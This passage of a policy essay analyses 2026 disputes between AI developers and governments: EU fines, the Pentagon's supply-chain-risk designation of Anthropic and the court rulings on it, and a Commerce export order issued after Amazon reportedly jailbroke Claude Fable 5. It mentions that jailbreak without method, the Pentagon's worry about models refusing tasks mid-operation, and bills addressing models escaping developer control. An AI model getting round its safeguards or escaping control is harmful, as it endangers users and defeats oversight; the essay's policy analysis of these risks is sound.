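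Leaving the EU is cheaper than paying a fine if the company's profit margin there is below the fine rate divided by the EU's share of its revenue. If the fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue, this threshold is 30 percent for a company that earns a tenth of its revenue in the EU and 9 percent for one that earns a third there. A company with little European business can therefore threaten to leave more credibly. The threshold is lower if the company would pay the fine once and then sell in Europe for several years. Over five years, a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would gain by leaving only if its margin were below 3 percent.

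Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who cites Bloomberg. That is below 15 percent, but it doesn't mean a company like Anthropic should leave. Operating margins are usually calculated after subtracting the cost of training models, which is the same whether or not Europeans use them. By leaving, the company would save only the cost of serving its European customers. If that cost is half of the $8 billion, leaving would cost the company $4 billion a year.

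A company that stays in the market has to pay for compliance as well as any fines, because paying a fine doesn't entitle it to keep breaking the rule. Suppose compliance costs $300 million a year and the company still has a one-in-four chance each year of a $1.2 billion fine, which adds $300 million a year on average. Staying then costs $600 million a year, compared with $4 billion for leaving.

Other markets can change this result in either direction. International businesses often want the same supplier everywhere, so by leaving, the company might also lose a tenth of its $32 billion of revenue outside the EU, and with it another $1.6 billion in profit. But other countries may copy a European rule once the company has accepted it, which could add, say, $1.2 billion a year in compliance costs that leaving would have avoided. If the company is short of computing power, it could also sell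 most of the capacity that Europeans had used to customers elsewhere. If this recovered three-quarters of the profit lost in Europe, leaving would cost only $1 billion.

| Assumptions ($ billion a year) | Cost of leaving | Cost of staying |
|---|---|---|
| Lost European profit against compliance and occasional fines | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| International customers leave too | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Other countries copy the rule | 4.0 | 1.8 |
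| The company resells most of the computing power | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Other countries copy the rule and the company resells most of the computing power | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The company would leave only in the last case. A regulator judging such a threat should therefore find out whether the company has customers waiting elsewhere and whether other governments are about to adopt the same rule. The answer to the first question can change within months as new data centers open.

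A company could also stop selling temporarily to force a concession while talks continue. The formula for threats then applies. Suppose European customers pay $8 billion a year for a service worth $12 billion to them, so they gain $4 billion. If they would gain $3 billion from a rival's product, a stoppage costs them only $1 billion a year, while the company loses $4 billion. Threatening to stop selling would then move the bargain against the company by half the difference, or $1.5 billion a year. The Commission could gain the same amount by threatening to restrict the model, because the losses are the same whichever side stops the sales. The stoppage would favor the company only if it cost Europe more than $4 billion a year, for example because businesses had rebuilt their work around a model that no rival could match.

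## Procurement exclusion and compulsory supply: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The European Commission can fine a developer or restrict its models. Washington can also stop buying from a developer, tell others to stop, or order the developer to deliver. In February 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened in a single meeting both to exclude Anthropic from procurement and to compel it to supply the military. It then excluded the company, and two federal courts have disagreed about whether that was legal. The lawsuits made many of the emails and deadlines public. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

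### Two restrictions

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. A Pentagon security agency cleared the company for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill their targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see what the Pentagon did with the model.

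In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the law sets the limits on the military, and that a vendor's terms of service should not add to them.

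One attempt at flexibility seems to have backfired. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Michael later cited this as evidence that Anthropic wanted to approve military operations. The offer to make exceptions may have worried the Pentagon more than the rule itself, because a commander who has to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation is exposed to hold-up.

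In January 2026 both sides made it harder for themselves to back down. Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, and Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on the same two uses. Both moves resemble the public commitments Schelling described and carry the same risk of stalemate. Hegseth's commitment was formally weaker because he could amend his own order, but exempting Anthropic would have invited every other supplier to ask for an exemption.

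The Pentagon's doubts also concerned a particular operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in it. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that press accounts in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

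### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

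Amodei refused in public two days later. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, in effect proposing that both sides take their outside options. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made the same point at the appeal hearing in May, arguing that the government could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs.

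The government did more than stop buying from Anthropic. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He allowed the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, his order covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and distribute Claude.

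Agencies complied within hours. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and the State Department told its staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. Negotiations continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

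Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president two main powers over suppliers. With a priority order, he can make a company accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defense and fill it before other customers' orders. With an allocation order, he can decide how materials, services and facilities are divided among uses. The Pentagon routinely uses priority orders, for example to get parts for ships and aircraft. Allocation orders are rare, and the president cannot use the Act to control a civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to defense.

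A company that willfully disobeys an order risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risk up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term is not, and the government can also ask a court to enforce the order. If the company obeys, customers cannot sue it for damages over delays the order causes.

The Act's effect on an AI company depends on what the order demands. The government could most easily defend an order for computing capacity ahead of private customers, because Anthropic already sells that service and the Act is meant to move a buyer to the front of the queue. But such an order would not have settled this dispute, because Anthropic was willing to serve the Pentagon.

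An order to supply the same model without the two restrictions is harder to judge. The government's lawyers could argue that Congress gave the president broad power over contracts he considers necessary, that Claude was already running on Pentagon systems, and that removing the restrictions would not require Anthropic to make anything new. The company's lawyers could reply that the Act gives the government's orders priority but does not let the government set the contract terms. Federal rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic's usage policy for its customers is arguably one of those terms. The government could answer that the rule covers only ordinary commercial terms such as price and payment. The Commerce Department, which writes the rules, could also change them.

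The government would have the weakest case if it ordered Anthropic to train a different model. Claude's refusals come partly from its training, and Anthropic cannot patch a finished model like ordinary software, so it would have to train a replacement. The rules let suppliers refuse orders for products they do not sell, and Anthropic does not sell that replacement. The ventilator order to General Motors is only a partial precedent for the government. The company had not been a ventilator maker, but it had already started work on ventilators with a partner when the order came.

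Anthropic could also challenge a retraining order as unconstitutional compelled speech, since training shapes what the model writes. The government could answer that it was buying a tool for its own use and that nobody would mistake the tool's output for Anthropic's opinion. Courts have not settled how far a model's output counts as its developer's speech, and no court has ruled on any of these uses of the Act against an AI company.

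Compulsion also has limited practical value. A compulsory order guarantees the government a minimum share in bargaining only if it delivers something useful. An order for the existing model would have given the Pentagon a usable Claude without the restrictions, but that model would have fallen further behind each time a developer released a better one. To keep up, the Pentagon would have had to compel each new model from engineers who objected and could resign. It would also have had to trust those models, and its lawyers later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly tamper with future versions.

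### Indispensable and a risk

Judge Lin considered Hegseth's two threats inconsistent, because using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. She found the same inconsistency in the government's later conduct. Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo of March 2, and two days later he told the company that a deal was close. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model for cyberdefense, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. She concluded that the government did not really fear sabotage.

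The two claims can both be true, though, because a supplier that is harder to replace can do more damage by refusing. The appeals court majority had this in mind when it warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted by Defense News. This is a hold-up problem for the buyer. But a buyer with this fear would normally bring in more suppliers to reduce its dependence. The fear does not explain why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor should drop it for unrelated work.

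The Pentagon's threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to supply Claude undercut each other because they implied different fallbacks. A buyer with plenty of good alternatives has little reason to compel supply, and a buyer that needs to compel it would hurt itself by excluding the supplier. Hegseth claimed to have many vendors and, in the same meeting, raised the possibility of forcing Anthropic to deliver. Anthropic could reasonably infer that Claude would be hard to replace. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company later pointed out in court that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use the model.

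### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once, and each has its own process for court challenges. A company excluded under the 2018 law can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On March 9, Anthropic filed a case there and another in California, before Judge Lin, challenging the designation under the older law, the presidential ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors.

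| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or conduct that would "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Court | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: for Anthropic | September 25, 2026: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

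Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on March 26, and in August she ruled against it on nearly every claim. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not discuss any. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it was written by Michael, who was negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

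The government also dropped the Pentagon's main technical argument, Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, after the company submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin found that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond first. She rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

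The government had already conceded in court that no law supported the ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. The Justice Department also said that the Section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, or from using it under a general license to write software for national security systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

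The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. It compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as MeriTalk quotes it, with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. In September the same three judges decided the case itself, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, within the meaning of the Act, by training it to refuse certain tasks. He did not doubt that it did so "with noble intentions", as RedState quotes him, but the Act does not require a bad motive.

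The majority also disagreed with Judge Lin about the Constitution. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's campaign for AI regulation. The majority also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and the Clearinghouse's summary indicates that she disagreed with the majority about the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

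Part of the split comes from the different wording of the two laws, which the majority relied on, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. But the judges also disagreed about what the restrictions were. Judge Lin treated them as contract terms, and the only refusals she discussed came from an ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem Anthropic then helped to fix. The majority looked at restrictions built into the model, which it said had stopped government users more than once. If the majority is right, Anthropic could have signed the Pentagon's contract and still met the definition of a risk, because it would still have trained Claude to refuse some things.

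Most commercial chatbots refuse some requests by design, so the ruling could reach far beyond Anthropic. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe the threats it had in mind. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "adversary" in Section 3252 but "any person" eight years later, and presumably intended the difference.

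On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

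### What Anthropic stood to lose

The contract was worth at most about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's sales. It would bring in up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, while Anthropic's listing documents reported $16.3 billion of revenue for half a year.

Anthropic feared a much larger loss of revenue from other customers. It estimated that if the ban and the designation stood in full, its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means between $2 billion and $5 billion, and the company's revenue for the year is twice the half-year figure, the loss would be between 6 and 15 percent of the year's revenue. The estimate helped Anthropic's case, although the government offered no evidence against it.

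More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defense. Law firms advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. All this happened before Judge Lin's first ruling on March 26. A threat can therefore make a company lose business for weeks even if the government has no legal power to carry it out.

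The government argued that Anthropic had suffered little, citing its growing revenue and valuation. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had by then blocked most of the measures. The injunction did not cover the designation under the 2018 Act, which stayed in force throughout. Anthropic's growth therefore suggests that it could live with exclusion from defense work alone, but it is weak evidence of how the company would have fared if every military supplier had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

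### What the Pentagon stood to lose

The Pentagon's alternatives were improving quickly. Within hours of its break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply it with AI. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He may have been right, but weak safeguards would not deter a buyer who wants fewer restrictions.

Replacing Claude would still take time. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on classified networks, according to the National Law Review, and its own clearance had taken a year and a half. A rival that already held a clearance would be quicker, but its models would still need security testing. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and trade associations told the court that contractors would have to rebuild some of what they sold to the government. Canadian Lawyer's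 *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reported that the military was still using Claude in the conflict with Iran six weeks after the ban.

That delay also made the dispute easier for the Pentagon to bear. Unlike a union that can stop a factory by striking, Anthropic could not switch off the models it had already delivered, and Amodei had promised an orderly handover. The Pentagon therefore kept using the existing models on the existing terms while it arranged replacements, so its impasse payoff was close to what it had before. Anthropic could put pressure on it only by withholding newer models.

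The court record contains no public estimate of the cost of replacing Claude. Suppose that switching cost the Pentagon $200 million a year in integration work and lost capability, including costs that contractors passed on. Suppose also that Anthropic spends half its revenue from each customer on serving that customer, and that the full ban would cost the company $3 billion a year in sales. Under the formula for threats, the Pentagon gains half the difference between the two sides' losses.

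| Scope of the exclusion | Anthropic loses ($ million a year) | Pentagon loses | Shift toward the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement only | 50 | 200 | −75 |
| Full ban on business with military suppliers | 1,500 | 200 | +650 |
| Full ban, but Anthropic recovers three-quarters of the lost profit by selling the computing power to others | 375 | 200 | about +90 |

In this example, declining to renew the contract would have weakened the Pentagon's position. Nearly all its leverage comes from cutting Anthropic off from other companies, and the government later admitted that the broadest version of that measure had no legal basis. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld falls between the first two rows, because it covers contractors' defense work but not their other business. The third row matters for a company short of computing power, as most frontier developers have been.

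The formula predicts how a threat shifts money, but Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over two sentences in a contract. In the emails that Judge Lin describes, they traded draft wording, with no sign that either side offered a better price in exchange for the clauses. Anthropic told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. By refusing, it showed that it valued keeping the clauses more than avoiding the loss it expected. That loss was smaller than the full threat if Anthropic thought that a court would step in. If it thought the full ban had an even chance of surviving, and the ban would cost $1.5 billion a year in profit, the expected loss was $750 million a year.

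### What the exclusion achieved

At least on paper, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, a supplier whose terms it disliked. The Clearinghouse writes that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Judge Lin that it had not yet terminated them. The Pentagon also won a ruling that makes its next threat more credible. Unless the full court reverses the panel, a developer negotiating with the Pentagon now has to consider that its model's built-in refusals could justify an exclusion.

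The Pentagon did not get what it had demanded. Anthropic has kept both restrictions, although it revised its general safety policy in the same month as the ultimatum. The government-wide ban and the order to contractors are blocked, and other agencies kept dealing with the company. Their interest in Anthropic's new model, Mythos, suggests that it restored some of the company's lost leverage, as the theory of investing to be hard to replace would predict. But Anthropic announced Mythos less than six weeks after the ban, too soon for the ban to have caused its development.

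Judge Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. If so, it was trying to influence other AI companies and contractors. It is hard to tell from this case whether that worked, because OpenAI's deal may have been nearly ready before February 27, and any company that gave in privately would have left no record. The ban did cause both fear and anger in the industry. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar action, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

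Anthropic was also an unusual target. Agencies accounted for less than 1 percent of its revenue, its sales were growing fast, and it had built its reputation on the kind of limit the Pentagon wanted to remove. A company that earned half its revenue from defense work would have had far more to lose by refusing and might have signed by the deadline. The government was also fighting a war during much of the dispute, and the D.C. Circuit gave weight to that when it declined to suspend the designation, so judges might be less deferential in peacetime.

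## Export licenses on AI models and chips

In June 2026 Anthropic came into conflict with another part of the US government, the Commerce Department, which licenses exports. Within hours of a letter from the department, nobody could use the company's two newest models. Access returned 18 days later, after Anthropic made promises about future releases. When chip makers bargained over export licenses in 2025, the government asked them for money.

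### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable and approved its release (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

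On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned the White House that Fable's safeguards could fail. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei argued that this jailbreak was specific and less dangerous than a broad one, according to Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*.

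At 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter required a license for Anthropic to export either model to any country or give any "foreign person" access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

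Anthropic cut off Americans too, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French engineer on a work visa in Chicago. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, adds that such a rule can reach a company's internal tools and automated systems if they pass a foreign employee's requests to the model.

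Talks resumed the next day, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again. On June 30 he lifted the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos stayed limited to approved organizations.

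### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic responded to the reported jailbreak by training a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and that these then go to an older model.

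Anthropic also made promises about the future. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) quotes Lutnick's summary, in which the company agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols, standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promises to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also assign staff to work alongside the testers, set aside computing power for government research, and share its threat reports with the government before publishing them.

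Anthropic had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years, so much of this was already happening. The extra staff and computing power probably cost it little, but the promise about releases may be a bigger concession. A company that has agreed to work with officials on each release will find it harder to launch a model over their objections, even though the promise gives the government no formal veto.

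### Bargaining threat or response to a jailbreak?

The order seems to have begun as a response to the jailbreak report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little reason to exaggerate. Officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before imposing restrictions, which they lifted after Anthropic built a fix. The published terms don't mention autonomous weapons or surveillance, the two subjects of the Pentagon dispute. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, denied any connection with that dispute and said the government had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to cooperate, according to Fortune (2026).

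Anthropic's main counterargument is that the jailbreak exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. It found that less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the only attack demonstration in Amazon's report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict, could also produce it. Officials could reply that a gap in a stronger model's safeguards might allow more harmful outputs than the examples found so far. Most of the public technical detail also comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down.

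The order was also broader than the problem required. A jailbreak of Fable matters because it might give the public abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted users of Mythos, but that is no reason to take Mythos away from those users. The letter also raised the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. That could justify keeping Mythos from some foreigners, but hardly from British or Canadian staff at an American security company.

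CEPA, a think tank, sees a pattern in which the administration increases the pressure each time Anthropic declines a request. Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. But any regulator is likely to order what a company has refused to do voluntarily, so two disputes with the same company cannot show a plan to punish it. The settlement is better evidence, because the government used its control over Fable to get promises about future models that it did not need in order to block Amazon's technique. A safety concern probably started the dispute, and the order then gave the government leverage for wider demands.

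### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department issued the June order through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would normally need. The department has often used such letters to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the breadth of the June order was unprecedented.

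American law also treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The June order depended on the claim that a foreigner who uses a model receives the technology behind it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that giving someone access to a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But people can also, with great effort, reconstruct source code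 from a finished program, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the order at least plausible. The government might argue that some answers, such as instructions for carrying out a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That argument would support a ban on those answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. Rozenshtein also notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. The bill would probably have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered remote use.

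The regulation that Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while his letter covered all foreigners. He also relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the department a power over emerging technologies that it had apparently never used. His case was strongest for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, and much weaker for ordinary customers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, but Lutnick lifted it a week later.

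### Why the company paid for the delay

Once the letter arrived, Anthropic lost sales every day until the government changed its mind. During the Pentagon dispute, the military had kept using the models already installed on its systems. The June order reversed these positions, because Anthropic's models now stayed off unless the two sides reached an agreement.

Anthropic could probably bear the lost sales. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $90 million a day. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, 18 days without them cost about $160 million, minus whatever customers spent on the company's older models instead. Anthropic's investors had more at stake. The company had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion, so a 1 percent fall would have erased more than $9 billion. Because the order applied "until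 further notice", investors had to guess how long it would last and whether the next model would be treated the same way.

Anthropic's best option was to settle quickly. Going to court would have been slow. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic got its first court order 17 days after suing, about as long as the whole export dispute lasted. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from the usual judicial review of agency actions, so Anthropic would have had to argue that the order was unconstitutional or exceeded the department's powers. It could also have applied for the license, but the department would have decided on the application.

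The order also had drawbacks for the government, but many of them will come later and affect others. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) cites Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, who argued that the order undermined the government's program for selling American AI abroad. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, writes that even American businesses began talking more about open models, although the most capable ones are Chinese and a future administration might ban them. If customers switch, Anthropic will lose some of its foreign revenue, which will leave Washington with less to threaten.

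### OpenAI agrees without an order

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked for a limited release and that OpenAI had told it which partners were taking part. According to The Next Web (2026), officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step toward a wider release within weeks and objected to making it permanent. Altman wrote that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

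OpenAI had seen two weeks earlier what could happen to a company that refused, so it probably took the request more seriously than it would have in May. If so, the June order benefited the government beyond the concessions from Anthropic. But OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. It described GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, as its most capable yet for cybersecurity, and wrote that uncertainty about misuse was one reason for releasing it in phases.

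Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, both critics of heavy AI regulation, predict that unexplained export orders "will make companies slow-walk new models" (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, 2026). Companies might instead show each model to officials earlier, which would take them less time than a recall. Kahn reports that the government was already working with the leading developers on voluntary cybersecurity standards, so that a company meeting them could reasonably expect no objection to a release.

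### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

Anthropic objected to how the government had stopped its models, but it accepts that a government should be able to block dangerous ones. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company asked for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, based on a Politico report, describes a bill that Anthropic later drafted. Under the bill, the government could halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department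 would assess the risk, only that department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington, D.C., could order a halt.

Truthout, a left-wing news site, considers the bill lax and notes that AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries. The thresholds could also be hard to meet in time, because evaluators may be able to show before an attack that a model makes one more likely, but not that an attack is imminent or would cost $1 billion. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, speaking before the bill became public, argued that rules will not work unless they change companies' incentives to test their models and fix problems.

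Under this bill, the department would have had to convince a judge in the June dispute that a jailbreak which mostly found known flaws threatened a catastrophe, and Fable would presumably have stayed online until the judge ruled. Anthropic would still have had reason to fix the problem, but much less reason to make promises about its next models.

According to CNA, a bipartisan group of senators discussed a different arrangement in September, in which the government could block the release of models it considered unsafe and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. A company could win its case and still lose most of the model's value, because a lead over rivals may last only months. But if the model were dangerous, blocking it would prevent harm during the case. The senators had not moved the proposal forward by late October.

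Members of the House had gone further in July with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. Read literally, the reference to the economy could cover almost any widely used model. Anthropic opposes a related proposal to require developers to build switches that can shut down a whole model if they lose control of it. In its October letter to Governor Newsom, it argued that disabling a single AI agent or cutting off a particular customer would be more effective. The June dispute gives this argument some support, since the new classifier dealt with the reported technique without taking Fable away from anyone. But if a model were acting against its developer's wishes, stopping one agent at a time might be too slow.

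The table compares the proposals with the June order. For the proposals, the last column is partly a guess because it relies on press accounts of drafts that could change.

| | Who can stop a model | What they must show | The model during a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Commerce Department, by private letter | Nothing specific in public | Off |
| Anthropic's bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured | On until the judge rules |
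| Senate talks | The government, subject to a later court challenge | That the model is unsafe | Off unless a court steps in |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Government officials | Risk to human life or the economy | Off |

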